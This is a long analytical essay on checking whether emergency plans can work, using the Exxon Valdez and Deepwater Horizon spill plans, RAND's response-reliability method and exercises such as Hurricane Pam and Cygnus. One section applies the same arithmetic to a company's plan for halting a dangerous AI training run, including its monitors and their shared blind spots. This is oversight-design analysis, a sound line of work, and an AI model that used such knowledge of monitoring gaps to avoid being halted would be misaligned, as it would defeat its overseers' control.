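Government scientists who traced the oil over the following three years made the estimates of what crews recovered and what remained.

Transport secretary Skinner and Environmental Protection Agency head Reilly told President Bush in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989) that Alyeska's larger scenario was "remarkably similar" to the real spill. Alyeska had therefore imagined nearly the right event, but it had assumed daylight, summer weather, perfect communications and a lighter wind than in its smaller scenario. Clarke thought it would be hard to invent better conditions for a response.

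The recovery figures are also easy to misread. The half of the oil that crews would recover "at sea" included oil that they would wash off the rocks and skim up later. The 5 per cent that would remain in the environment excluded another 15 per cent that would "naturally disperse", although dispersed oil would presumably remain in the environment too. Clarke admitted that he couldn't work out the difference between these two categories.

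### Four numbers for every promise

The check starts with a list of every action the planners promise. For each one, the judge needs four numbers: how much the event would require, how much is on hand, when it would arrive, and when it would stop being useful. Alyeska's planners worked out the first number for part of the job, listing 136 sensitive places and calculating how much boom it would take to protect them. But according to Skinner and Reilly, they gave no clear guidance on the people and equipment needed to set out the boom, or on how long that would take.

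For the larger scenario's main promises, the list would have looked roughly like this on the night of the spill:

| Promise | Needed | On hand | Arrival | Useful until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround the leaking ship with boom | Enough to hold millions of gallons | 7,000 feet, off the barge that carried it | 12 to 15 hours | About 5 hours, when most of the oil was out |
| Skim half the oil | Capacity for 4.2 million gallons | Equipment for a spill of 42,000 to 84,000 gallons | A few skimmers in the first day | A few days, until the oil thickened or the weather broke |
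| Spray dispersant | Nearly 500,000 gallons | Under 4,000 gallons at the terminal | 18 to 41 hours | The third night, when gales began |
| Burn the oil | Fireproof boom | None at Valdez | Second evening, for a test | The third evening, when the weather changed |

The boom was supposed to travel on a barge, but the barge was under repair and workers had unloaded it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter to Alyeska's president, the planners had allowed two and a half hours for preparing the barge and another two and a half for towing it about thirty miles. In darkness and poor weather, loading took ten hours and towing took five. Even if the crew had loaded on schedule, the barge would have been two and a half hours late, because nobody could tow it at the twelve miles an hour that the timetable required. Skinner and Reilly put the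 tow at only two hours. The federal log in IncidentNews' *T/V Exxon Valdez* (1989) records the barge arriving by three in the afternoon, which fits the five-hour figure better.

The Safety Board called the barge's delay unwarranted but concluded that it had "no material impact" because the spill was so large. The tanker had lost 10.1 million gallons within about five hours, so a barge that arrived on time would still have faced the whole slick.

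The shortage of skimmers was worse. The General Accounting Office reported in *Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989) that Alyeska had assembled people and equipment only for the spill it considered most likely, which it estimated at 42,000 to 84,000 gallons. In the larger scenario, its crews were to recover 4.2 million gallons at sea, at least fifty times the spill it was equipped for. Alyeska's officials said that outside resources would make up the difference. Skimmers also have to empty their tanks, and the response barge was not certified to take oil. Once the oil had weathered to the consistency of axle grease, it clogged the hoses, and the skimmers worked at about a tenth of their designed rate.

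The dispersant calculation is the simplest. The usual rough dose is one gallon for every twenty gallons of oil, so 10.1 million gallons of oil would need about 500,000 gallons of dispersant. At 8:30 on the first morning, Alyeska formally requested permission to spread 50,000 gallons starting at 2 p.m. It had less than 4,000 gallons at the terminal, with no spraying equipment or aircraft. Another 16,800 gallons were in Kenai and Anchorage. Together, these supplies could have treated about 4 per cent of the oil.

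Alyeska had admitted part of this in advance. Its planners wrote that dispersants would be difficult to apply effectively because the equipment had to come from Arizona and the company needed government approval, but they still presented dispersants as an important option.

Exxon took over the response on the second day. By the end of the fourth, it had flown in 274 tons of boom, skimmers, dispersant and spraying gear from around the world, and the Coast Guard told the auditors that no government agency could have bought supplies so fast. Judged by tonnage alone, Exxon's response would rate highly, but gales in the Sound on the third night, with winds that Clarke puts at 70 miles an hour, had already scattered the oil.

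An inspector could have found out beforehand what was in the warehouse, what storage was missing and where the aircraft were, and comparing 4,000 gallons with 500,000 would have taken no expertise. Nobody could have predicted the rate of the leak or the date of the gale.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The four numbers depend on the conditions the planners assumed, so the next step is to rerun the scenario with one condition made worse, then restore it and worsen another. Worsening everything at once teaches little, because any plan fails if enough goes wrong. Clarke concedes that the true worst case in Prince William Sound is complete immobilisation.

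With the 200,000-barrel scenario, the results would be something like these:

- Make it dark. Loading slows down, and pilots can't guide the skimmers to the thickest oil.
- Put the barge in the repair yard. The booms arrive after the oil has spread. Keeping a second loaded barge would fix this, and the Safety Board recommended one.
- Let the telephones fail. Valdez had fewer than 4,000 people and a small exchange, and in the first week several thousand calls did not connect. Responders couldn't order what they lacked.
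- Delay one permission. The Coast Guard officer in charge allowed the first dispersant trial six and a half hours after Alyeska's formal request. Alaska approved a burn on the first day, but Exxon received the permit on the second.
- Raise the wind. Booms leak, small boats run for shelter and aircraft stay on the ground.

The conditions during the spill may have limited both dispersants and booms. Dispersants need waves to mix them into the oil. The sea was so calm during the first trials that the officer in charge judged the dispersants ineffective, although the federal log lists the trials on the second and third days as successful. He authorised full use only after a trial on the third afternoon in four-foot seas and a 20-knot wind, and the gale grounded the aircraft that night. Booms work better in calmer water, because oil starts to slip under an ordinary boom when water moves past it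 at about three-quarters of a knot. Even the 1.6-knot currents that Alyeska allowed for could therefore have been too fast.

Alyeska's smaller scenario assumed that, in an eight-knot wind, skimmers would recover a quarter of the oil and dispersant would break up another quarter. Wind that light would have helped the boom crews but made the dispersant ineffective, so the planners should not have counted the full amount from both. Comparing the scenario with the dispersant's instructions would have revealed the conflict without a drill.

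This method doesn't account for cases where several things go wrong together, and their probability has to be calculated separately. It is good at distinguishing problems that could have been fixed cheaply from those that could not have been fixed at all. Alyeska could not have prevented bad weather, but it could have afforded a loaded barge, a stock of fireproof boom and spare telephone lines.

### Was it a sound plan, badly carried out?

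Many people in Alaska thought Alyeska could have responded better to the Exxon Valdez spill. The water was "as calm as glass" for most of the first two days. A state official who had boarded the tanker told Clarke that the oil beside it was three or four feet deep and that someone with a hose could have sucked it up. Alyeska's president allegedly went back to sleep after the first call from the ship, although Skinner and Reilly record that the company opened its emergency centre within 45 minutes. Its full emergency crew took at least fourteen hours to arrive. Another official compared the managers to an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive to ask what to do.

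Clarke accepts that there was some of this, but argues that it mattered less than people thought, because the plan was wrong for a large spill and no amount of willpower would have made it work.

The disagreement can be settled by estimating how much oil would have escaped if the plan had been carried out perfectly. If everyone had responded immediately, the barge had left on time and the weather had suited every tool, nearly all the oil would still have escaped, because Alyeska had too little equipment and dispersant. An expert who advised the General Accounting Office estimated that even if Alyeska had started with everything that it and others had assembled in the Sound by August 1989 in response to the spill, crews could have recovered only 35 to 45 per cent of the oil in ideal conditions. Coast Guard officials told the auditors that recovering 10 to 15 per cent was typically the best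 that could be expected after a major spill.

Alyeska had promised to recover 65 per cent of the oil, including oil from the shore, but crews recovered about 14 per cent. Very roughly, more money and practice could have raised that to 40 per cent. The critics of the response had a good case, since bad preparation left nearly three million gallons of oil unrecovered. But the plan would have been a fantasy document even if Alyeska had carried it out superbly, because it promised far more than a well-prepared response could have recovered.

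The American Petroleum Institute, which represents the oil industry, more or less conceded the point that June, about ten weeks after the Alaska spill. It acknowledged that nobody anywhere had effectively contained a major spill, and that the industry lacked the people and equipment for a spill of nine million gallons anywhere on the American coast. This admission applied to every large-spill plan in the country.

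### Why nobody had done the sum

Clarke thinks greed was a real but insufficient explanation. Alyeska's job was to move oil cheaply, and equipment that sits in a warehouse for thirty years earns nothing. But the Coast Guard and the state also accepted the plan, and they had no profits to protect.

He proposes the "disqualification heuristic", a mental shortcut by which experts filter out information that contradicts their belief that a system is safe and give weight to information that supports it. Most heuristics are useful, but this one is dangerous because it leads experts to dismiss the facts that should prompt a better plan. Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins of the Coast Guard, who later led the federal clean-up, reacted to the news by saying, "That's impossible," because "we have the perfect system". Exxon Shipping said the accident was worse than its worst-case scenarios.

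The risks were known. When Congress debated the pipeline, oil officials testified that accidents were "bound to happen". At least one spill of over 7.5 million gallons could be expected somewhere in the world every year. An earthquake had destroyed the original town of Valdez in 1964. The one reassuring fact was that tankers had made more than 8,700 passages through the Sound in twelve years without a major disaster (Alaska Oil Spill Commission, 1990).

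By the same reasoning as for the years without a nuclear attack, 8,700 safe trips are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as one in 2,900 per trip, or one disaster every four years at about 725 trips a year. The true figure was probably much lower, but the record was too short to establish that. Alyeska nonetheless disbanded its full-time spill team in 1981, four years after the oil began to flow, and gave the work to staff who had other jobs.

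The disqualification heuristic is hard to distinguish from simple thrift. Adding a 30-knot wind to the scenario would have cost Alyeska nothing, but regulators could then have made it pay for whatever the scenario showed to be missing. A planner who is half aware of this has a reason not to consider strong winds, and from outside that looks the same as sincere overconfidence. Better evidence for Clarke's view is that Alyeska neglected precautions that were almost free, such as keeping the barge loaded. Clarke also points out that air-safety inspectors welcome even inaccurate accident reports, because these may reveal a failure nobody has thought of. Inspectors have budgets too, so the habit of disregarding unwelcome information can be resisted.

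A second explanation is spurious consensus, in which the people running a hazardous activity assume that everyone else shares their estimate of the risk and accepts the risk. Oil paid for 85 per cent of Alaska's state budget, and few people had opposed development, so the industry and the state assumed that the public agreed with them. Clarke writes that they also assumed, without public debate, that the money justified any risk, that the pipeline was the only risk worth studying, and that responsibility for spills at sea was clear.

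The third assumption was false. Alyeska believed that Exxon would take over after a major spill, but its procedures didn't provide for this. Exxon had twice sent the state a proposed clean-up plan, and the state had returned it both times, saying the law did not require one. Skinner and Reilly found that only one of the six plans covering the Sound dealt with a spill of this size. Because several agencies had written or approved the plans, it looked as if each had judged the Sound safe.

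Clarke's remaining explanation is over-organisation. Large organisations simplify decisions by turning them into routines, which makes them good at what they do every day and poor at most other things. His own university could park thousands of cars, but getting a refund was more trouble than it was worth. Exxon was similarly good at exploring for and moving oil. In Alaska, he argues, the belief that a disaster would not happen had also become part of standard procedure, so more structure would not have helped.

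Skinner and Reilly drew nearly the opposite lesson. They complained that the industry plans did not refer to each other or specify who would be in command, and they wanted one command structure agreed in advance. Clarke says the strong form of his thesis is overstated. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because six plans can contain too many procedures and still not specify who is in charge.

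### The fishers at Sawmill Bay

Clarke's best example of over-organisation is the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay. Fishers from Cordova and other villages asked Exxon, then the state, to protect it with boom, without success. They pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. People in Prince William Sound called this the Battle of Sawmill Bay. Clarke says that for several days no major organisation had acted to protect this hatchery or any other.

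Skinner and Reilly write that federal officials had made four hatcheries a priority and deployed equipment to protect them. They give no date, so the equipment may have arrived after the fishermen had started. The two groups also overlapped later, and by 10 April Exxon's response staff included 378 fishermen.

Clarke contrasts this with Alyeska's promise, in the smaller scenario, to boom Shoup and Sawmill Bays within six hours. But Prince William Sound has two Sawmill Bays. The scenario probably meant the one near Valdez and Shoup Bay, while the hatchery was at the other, on Evans Island, far to the south-west.

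The fishers succeeded partly because the oil took days to drift to Evans Island, which left time for boom to arrive from another continent. At the tanker, boom was nearly useless after five hours. The fishers also needed only enough boom to span the bay, however large the slick grew. They had boats, they knew the water, and their living depended on the fish. Their success is good evidence that a plan to defend a few named bays, with the boom already bought, would have passed the check that Alyeska's plan for the open Sound failed, but it is weak evidence that a loose group could have handled the whole spill.

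### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

Twenty-one years later, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed eleven people and left a well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP, which owned most of the well, had a 582-page regional spill plan and a 52-page plan for the site. The federal government had approved both in 2009. Pritchard, Lush and Mohr (2010) reviewed the plans for the Associated Press in *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed*. BP had listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live there. It had also named Peter Lutz as a wildlife expert to consult, four years after his death, and given several wrong telephone numbers.

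At a congressional hearing that June, it emerged that other oil companies also mentioned walruses in their Gulf plans, and that some listed the same dead expert. The companies had used the same contractor, and plans that had looked like separate judgements about the Gulf were largely the same text.

The plan's mention of walruses became famous, but it didn't harm the response. In a morning, someone could have removed it and replaced the dead expert with a living one, and the plan would have been just as bad at collecting oil. The errors did suggest that nobody had rehearsed with the plan, because a rehearsal would have shown that the telephone numbers didn't work.

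BP's claim that it could recover about 490,000 barrels of oil a day deserved more attention. The official estimate is that the well released 4.9 million barrels, an average of about 56,000 a day, so BP's claimed capacity was more than eight times the flow. The government's accounting of where the oil went found that skimmers removed about 3 per cent of the total. This was roughly 147,000 barrels in 87 days, less than a third of what BP had claimed it could recover in one day. Engineers captured about 17 per cent directly from the well, mostly with equipment they built or adapted during the emergency.

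BP calculated its number under federal rules, which let a company count 20 per cent of each skimmer's rated throughput, as if it ran day and night, and add up the whole fleet. Even with that discount, the figure was too high for the open sea. A skimmer reaches its rated throughput only in thick oil, and a slick at sea soon spreads until most of it is thinner than a coat of paint. Crews spend their time looking for patches worth skimming and then pump up mostly water. BP and its regulators had based the estimate on what the machines could do in good conditions, without checking what they had recovered at sea.

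Clarke told Grist that the Interior Department had gone along with BP's claim to be ready. Its officials already had reason to doubt the claim. In Prince William Sound, even with thick oil and a fleet from around the world, skimmers had worked at about a tenth of their designed rate, half the rate the rules allowed BP to assume.

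## Estimating the chance that every step works

Counting the equipment shows whether a response would be large enough if everyone did their part on time, but not how likely that is. Alyeska owned a barge for carrying boom, but on the night of the *Exxon Valdez* spill it was empty and under repair.

Brian Jackson, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, has tried to estimate how likely an emergency response is to work. Jackson (2008), in *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, objected that officials mostly judge preparedness by what they have bought or by what went wrong last time. A plan that relies on one road and one source of vehicles is less likely to get supplies through than a plan with several routes, even if their warehouses are identical. He proposed measuring response reliability, the probability that a response system delivers what an event of a given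 size requires. Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, showed how to estimate it using techniques that engineers apply to circuit boards and spacecraft. FEMA, which had evaluated LILCO's exercise, paid for the work.

### Fifteen hundred treatments

The analysis starts with an invented emergency that is simple enough to analyse completely. Some people need a medical treatment within a fixed time. The local response organisation has 300 responders and keeps all its supplies at one staging area. Each responder can treat about five people in that time.

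The analysis goes in this order:

1. Define the required output. Here it is the number of people treated in time, and the planned maximum is 300 × 5 = 1,500.
2. Map the steps. Four get the response started: receiving the news, calling out staff, getting them to the staging area and setting up a command. Five more repeat for every patient: taking the call, assessing the need, assigning a responder, travelling and treating.
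3. List how each step can fail. The example has ten failures, among them patchy radios, heavy traffic, missing supplies and a flood of calls from people who don't need help. Each failure gets a link to every step it would disturb. An absent leader disturbs five steps, while missing supplies disturb one.
4. Estimate how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Jackson and his co-authors sort the probabilities into bands, from under 1 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent, and do the same for the share of the response that each failure would cost.

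Two of the ten failures, missing supplies (0.5 per cent probability) and a crowd disrupting the staging area (1.5 per cent), stop the response altogether. The other eight only slow it down. Some failures can happen only at the start and others at any moment, and a late failure does less harm.

The last step is to plot the probability that everyone who needs treatment gets it against the number of people who need it. A failure that stops everything at the outset lowers the whole curve by the probability of that failure. A failure that can stop the work at any time lowers the curve most for large incidents, since a small one may already be over. A failure that slows the work by a tenth matters only when the number of people is close to the maximum that can be treated.

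Jackson and colleagues simulated 1,000 responses to get the curve. When all ten failures are possible, reliability stays near 100 per cent up to about 1,000 patients and above 90 per cent at 1,200 to 1,300, then drops steeply. The planned figure of 1,500 is optimistic even when nothing goes wrong, because average output in the simulation is 1,450. Output varies randomly around that average, and a faultless response reaches 1,500 only about one time in ten.

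The area under the curve equals the average number of people treated, which was 1,448 without failures and 1,382 with them, a loss of under 5 per cent. Improvements can be compared by how much they raise this average. The simulated gains and the costs in the table below come from the RAND example, and the costs are only illustrative. The third column is a rough check by hand, which multiplies each failure's probability by the share of output it destroys (halved if the failure can happen at any moment) and by 1,450.

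| Change | Extra people treated, simulated | By hand | Illustrative yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the radios | 5 | 3 | $500,000 |
| Handle unnecessary calls | 17 | 8 | $250,000 |
| Cover for an absent leader | 19 | 12 | $150,000 |
| Control the crowd | 9 | 11 | $50,000 |
| Fix logistics at the staging area | 6 | 4 | $250,000 |
| Add almost 2 per cent more capacity | 33 | 24 | $200,000 |

The hand-calculated losses from all ten failures add up to about 63 people, close to the simulated 66. The individual gains agree less well because an average over 1,000 random runs is uncertain by about five people either way, so the gap between 5 and 9 is too small to mean much. Extra capacity ranks first in both columns.

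That result depends on the system already working well. When the researchers made every failure five times as likely and, where possible, five times as damaging, the average fell to 549. Handling the unnecessary calls then helped almost six times as much as the extra capacity. An organisation that fails to deliver most of what it has should find out why before it buys more of everything.

### Chains, backups and shared causes

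A response with spare capacity can tolerate slowing down, but many plans have no slack and fail if any step fails. If a plan has *n* such steps, and each works with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step plan has about a 0.60 chance of working if each step has a 0.95 chance, and about a 0.35 chance if each step has a 0.90 chance. For the whole plan to have a 0.90 chance, each of the ten steps needs a chance of about 0.99.

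The same multiplication gives only about a 65 per cent chance that none of the ten failures in the RAND example occurs. Something therefore goes wrong in roughly one response in three, but most patients still get their treatment.

Backups, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If each of *k* independent alternatives works with probability *p*, and any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one radio system works 80 per cent of the time, adding a second raises the chance that at least one works to 96 per cent, and a third raises it to over 99 per cent. Jackson argues that the cost of spare equipment is not waste, even though the equipment looks idle in most years, because it pays for a real gain in performance.

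Both formulas hold only if failures are independent, and in emergencies they usually aren't. Suppose that each radio system still works 80 per cent of the time, but half of its failures come from power cuts that silence every system at once. The chance that at least one of two systems works is then 89 per cent instead of 96, and adding more systems can't raise it above 90. At Valdez, for example, responders had many telephones but only one small exchange.

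When steps in a chain share a cause of failure, the simple formula can underestimate the chance that the plan works. If ten steps at 0.95 always fail together, the plan works 95 per cent of the time, and if no two ever fail together, it works 50 per cent of the time. The formula's figure of 0.60 lies between these limits and is right only if the steps are independent. However the failures are connected, a chain is never more reliable than its weakest step.

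### Seventy reports and no curve

Jackson and his co-authors also tried the method on a realistic emergency, a large leak of chlorine gas. Responders must keep people out of the cloud, by evacuating them or telling them to stay indoors, and treat exposed people before their injuries become permanent. The researchers listed more than 250 ways parts of this response could fail.

Those parts also depend on one another, which created a further problem. Commanders need good judgement to assess the scene, exhausted responders make poor decisions, and nobody can protect responders properly without assessing the scene. The method handles failures one at a time, and the RAND team concede that it leaves out collapses in which many small failures add up.

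To estimate the probabilities, they used after-action reports, which agencies write after an emergency. They collected 160 reports and analysed 70, covering 65 incidents, nearly all of them real. They found 1,213 failures. The largest groups were in setting up and running the emergency operations centre (216) and in communications (184). The most common single failure was a team lacking the right equipment or training (56 cases).

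These counts are hard to turn into probabilities. A 58-page report on Seattle's response to an earthquake in 2001 yielded 213 failures, while an 80-page report on a chemical explosion in Mississippi yielded one. The Mississippi response may have gone better, but federal investigators of chemical accidents often write mainly about the plant's operators and hardly mention the emergency services. The two people classifying the failures also disagreed a good deal at first, partly about whether to count problems that had nearly happened.

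Severity was even harder to judge. One report records that a sheriff's deputy briefly held up an emergency coordinator at a ferry crossing, but it is impossible to tell whether her late arrival made any difference. The researchers therefore looked closely at a single accident, the 2005 train crash at Graniteville, South Carolina, where escaping chlorine killed nine people. They identified 68 failures and rated almost 60 per cent of them minor or negligible and just over 20 per cent serious. Three could have ended the response. The ratings were judgement calls, and a word like "chaotic" in a report was enough for a failure to be rated serious.

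Jackson and colleagues did not draw a reliability curve for the chlorine response. They blame the reports, and suggest that agencies could make them far more useful by noting how much each problem mattered. That seems right, and it would take little effort. But even with reports on dozens of real emergencies, these specialists could complete the calculation only for an emergency they had made up.

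### Halting a training run in 24 hours

The same arithmetic applies to a plan for stopping an AI training run, the computation that produces a new model and often lasts weeks or months. For example, a company might promise to halt any run within 24 hours of the model showing a dangerous ability. The probabilities in this example are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds in its allotted time, given that the earlier steps did.

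| Step | Time allowed | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the danger | 8 hours | 0.70 |
| An engineer reports it to senior staff | 2 hours | 0.90 |
| Someone with authority orders a halt | 8 hours | 0.80 |
| Staff shut down the run | 2 hours | 0.95 |
| Staff confirm that nothing is still running | 4 hours | 0.90 |

The product is 0.43, so the company would break its promise more often than it kept it, even though no step looks hopeless. Each probability already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them doesn't require assuming that the steps are independent. But this makes the probabilities harder to estimate, since someone has to judge how well a decision will go after a late and confused report.

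The next table shows one change at a time. Each backup is an independent second attempt with the same chance of success as the first.

| Single change | Effect on the step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second monitor | 0.70 to 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Add a second reporting route | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Give a deputy authority to order a halt | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Add a second way to shut down | 0.95 to 0.998 | 0.45 |
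| Add a second confirmation | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Let the engineer on duty order the halt | one step at 0.95 replaces two worth 0.72 together | 0.57 |

A second attempt at a step that works with probability *p* multiplies the reliability of the whole plan by 2 − *p*, so it always helps most at the weakest step. It helps least at the shutdown switch, which is probably the easiest part to demonstrate to a visitor.

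Removing a step helps most. If the engineer on duty may stop the run without asking anyone, reporting and deciding become one action. This is only slightly better than adding a second monitor, though, and the advantage disappears if the engineer would use that authority less than about 94 per cent of the time. Engineers might well hesitate to stop an expensive run on their own. Some would also stop it unnecessarily, and the company would have to accept that in advance.

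The second monitor also helps less if it looks for the same warning signs as the first, because both will then miss the same dangers. Suppose that one danger in five is of a kind that neither would detect, while each still catches 70 per cent overall. Together they catch 79 per cent instead of 91, and the plan's chance of working is only 0.48, lower than with the deputy. The deputy is the better choice whenever more than one danger in eight is of that kind, provided that the deputy's judgement is independent. A deputy who answers to the same chief executive and has to meet the same launch date may not be independent.

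The example also has a reliability curve, because the plan is less likely to work when the run is spread over more data centres. If staff have to shut down each site separately, with a 0.95 chance of success at each, the original plan works with probability 0.43 for one site, 0.35 for five and 0.16 for twenty. A rehearsal at one site would therefore provide little evidence about whether the plan would work at twenty.

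### When nobody knows the probabilities

The 0.70 for detection is a guess, because there is no large set of attempts to halt dangerous training runs from which to calculate a success rate. Multiplying five such guesses gives a figure with two decimal places, which makes it seem better supported than it is. Clarke's planners presented uncertainty as calculable risk to reassure people, and a critic who announces that a plan has a 43 per cent chance of working does the same to alarm them.

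The objection is correct about single figures, but ranges do better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people who know the company can agree only that detection works between 40 and 90 per cent of the time, reporting between 80 and 95, the decision between 50 and 95, shutdown between 90 and 99 and confirmation between 70 and 95. The whole plan then works between 10 and 76 per cent of the time. That range is too wide to rank the company against a competitor. But even at the top of the range the plan fails about one time in four, so nobody who accepts these figures can also accept an unqualified promise to halt any run.

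Break-even values require less precise estimates. With the other four steps as in the first table, detection must succeed at least 81 per cent of the time for the plan to work more often than not. People can usefully argue about whether the true figure is above or below 81 without knowing it exactly. The one-in-eight threshold for the second monitor works the same way. If everyone thinks the shared blind spot is far bigger than that, the company can appoint the deputy without agreeing on an exact figure.

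Jackson and colleagues take a similar view of rough numbers. They want anyone who uses them to test how much the conclusions change when the figures do, and they think even poor estimates can help compare options if the errors are consistent. For a new kind of event, the errors may not be consistent. Estimators may be fairly accurate about a shutdown, which they have done before, but wildly wrong about detection, which is new to them, and such uneven errors can reverse a comparison.

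The list may also be incomplete. Leaving out a failure treats it as impossible, which makes the calculated reliability too high. RAND's chlorine analysis includes a category for "other" failures in each branch, but nobody can put a sensible probability on that category for an unprecedented event. The result may also be too low, because people improvise around problems in ways that machines can't. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

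The map is still useful despite these problems. The RAND team found that counting the failures, and the number of steps each would disrupt, helps show where to start. An emergency official told them that agencies still do much of their planning separately, and that the map exposed the problems this can cause. For the training run, a map with no numbers would show whether the same person has to receive the report and order the halt, who decides when that person is on a flight, and whether the monitoring and the shutdown controls depend on the same login. If no one can name the person with authority to stop the run, a more precise probability would not help the company fix that.

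The map also shows which guesses are most worth replacing with measurements, for instance by timing the steps in an exercise. In *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, Jackson and McKay use the same analysis to design exercises that focus on where problems are most likely.

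## Testing a plan with exercises and preparedness scores

An exercise can replace some of these guesses with measurements. A company that wants to know whether its staff can shut down a training run within two hours can ask them to describe the procedure or carry it out, but only a real shutdown will show how long it takes. Researchers also score countries' preparedness by checking which laws, laboratories and plans they have. Both methods can fail as plans do, by reassuring people without giving them new information.

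### What each kind of exercise can show

Emergency managers classify exercises by how much of the response participants carry out. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without moving people or equipment. In a functional or command-post exercise, they work from their command centres with real telephones and deadlines, while a control team plays everyone outside those centres. In a full-scale exercise, they deploy people and equipment and carry out the plan in real time. Any of these can also be run as a no-notice exercise, where participants don't know when it will start.

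| Exercise | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Two people who each think the other is in charge, missing legal powers, steps nobody has planned | How long anything takes and whether the equipment works |
| Functional | Slow decisions, lost messages, overloaded staff | Whether crews could do what the command centre orders |
| Full-scale | Travel and set-up times, broken equipment, shortages | Behaviour under real danger, and events much larger than the exercise |
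| No-notice | What the staff on duty can do with what is in the warehouse that day | How the response holds up over weeks or months |

A tabletop exercise would probably have exposed the confusion between Alyeska and Exxon over who would handle a major spill, but not how slowly crews loaded the barge in the dark. Even an announced full-scale exercise might have missed the empty barge, because the company could have loaded it the day before. For events that nobody can stage, such as a sudden acceleration of AI progress, discussion is often the only option. RAND's games on advanced AI are discussion-based.

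Health officials in New York ran something close to a no-notice test. According to Drudge Retort's *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test*, which reposts part of a news article, they sent professional actors into health facilities with make-up, fake coughs and a story about a sick duck to see whether staff would suspect bird flu. Staff reacted slowly and used protective equipment inconsistently, and only 60 per cent of the facilities passed. If the staff took the actors for real patients, the test showed how the front desk responds on an ordinary day, which managers can't learn by asking.

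### Whether a test can fail

Passing an exercise is good evidence for a plan only if a bad plan would probably have failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge is 50 per cent confident that a plan is usable. In a demanding exercise, usable plans might pass nine times out of ten and unusable ones three times out of ten. A pass then raises the judge's confidence to 75 per cent, and a failure lowers it to about 13. If the organisers help everyone through, so that usable plans always pass and unusable ones pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises confidence only to 51 per cent. Even a long list of successful exercises can therefore be weak evidence that a plan is usable.

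In 2002 the American armed forces held a large war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid using radio. He then sank sixteen American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers restored the fleet and continued, which was defensible because thousands of people had come to practise for weeks and would otherwise have gone home. But the organisers then restricted what the enemy could do, and Van Riper gave up his command. The military conceded in its final report that the ending had become scripted. The American victory therefore could not show that the new tactics worked.

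The choice of scenario can have the same effect less obviously. Planners who write their own test tend to choose conditions their plan can handle, as Alyeska's did when they assumed daylight and light winds. The public inquiry into Britain's response to Covid-19 recommended that outside experts challenge the design of pandemic exercises. After an exercise, somebody has to report the findings to people who can act on them, and fixing most of the problems takes money or staff time. Officials in Louisiana had trouble getting the money or staff time, and officials in Britain had nearly all of these problems.

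### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 FEMA and the state of Louisiana brought officials from about fifty organisations to Baton Rouge to plan for a hurricane hitting New Orleans. The imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, had winds of 120 miles an hour, dropped up to 20 inches of rain and pushed water over the levees. The organisers expected such a storm to kill more than 60,000 people. Participants spent most of their time in working groups, each drafting part of a response plan, so the exercise was closer to a planning workshop than a rehearsal.

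Hurricane Katrina struck thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005. Much of the scenario proved accurate. Most of New Orleans flooded, and more than a million people were driven from their homes. Over a thousand people died in Louisiana, far fewer than in the scenario, partly because most residents left in time, whereas Pam's designers had assumed that only about a third would.

The working groups had foreseen such a flood, and had seen that rescuers would take people to the nearest dry ground and that buses would then have to collect them. Yet FEMA did not direct the federal transportation department to send buses until early on 31 August, two days after landfall, and thousands of people waited on raised roads and at the Superdome stadium. The organisers had also left most of the pre-storm evacuation out of the exercise, although perhaps 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car.

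The participants had planned to finish the work at later meetings. According to the Senate committee that investigated the response, one follow-up session fell through partly because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. When Katrina arrived, parts of the plan were still in draft and the arrangements for buses were unfinished. The exercise did help where officials had got further. Louisiana's health department used an idea from Pam to set up a large temporary medical centre at the state university in Baton Rouge.

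### Exercise Cygnus

Britain had practised much more. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) lists thirteen exercises on infectious disease between 2003 and 2018. The most important, Exercise Cygnus, took place over three days in October 2016. It simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (partnerships that coordinate emergency services and councils in each area). It was a command-post exercise built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

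The participants concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Hospitals proposed moving patients into social care to free beds, but nobody had arranged the support that social care would then need. Departments had planned separately. Many participants relied on their memories of the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010 rather than on the written plans.

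Relying on experience instead of the plan is common, and it isn't always bad. *The value of crisis plans* (2020), a case study of a water pollution incident in Sweden, describes staff who handled the crisis using their professional experience. They did not use the plan, which other people had written for other purposes. The paper argues that a plan becomes valuable when the task is unfamiliar. Memories of swine flu were a poor guide to a pandemic that might kill hundreds of thousands of people, because swine flu had been fairly mild.

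Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu, and officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work. The Inquiry's evidence on what followed looks like this:

| Matter | What happened to it before Covid-19 |
|---|---|
| The conclusion that the plans were insufficient | Nobody raised it at the ministers' meeting |
| Keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, stronger measures against transmission | Ministers agreed to consider all three, and the board's work plan omitted them |
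| A draft emergency law | Officials finished it |
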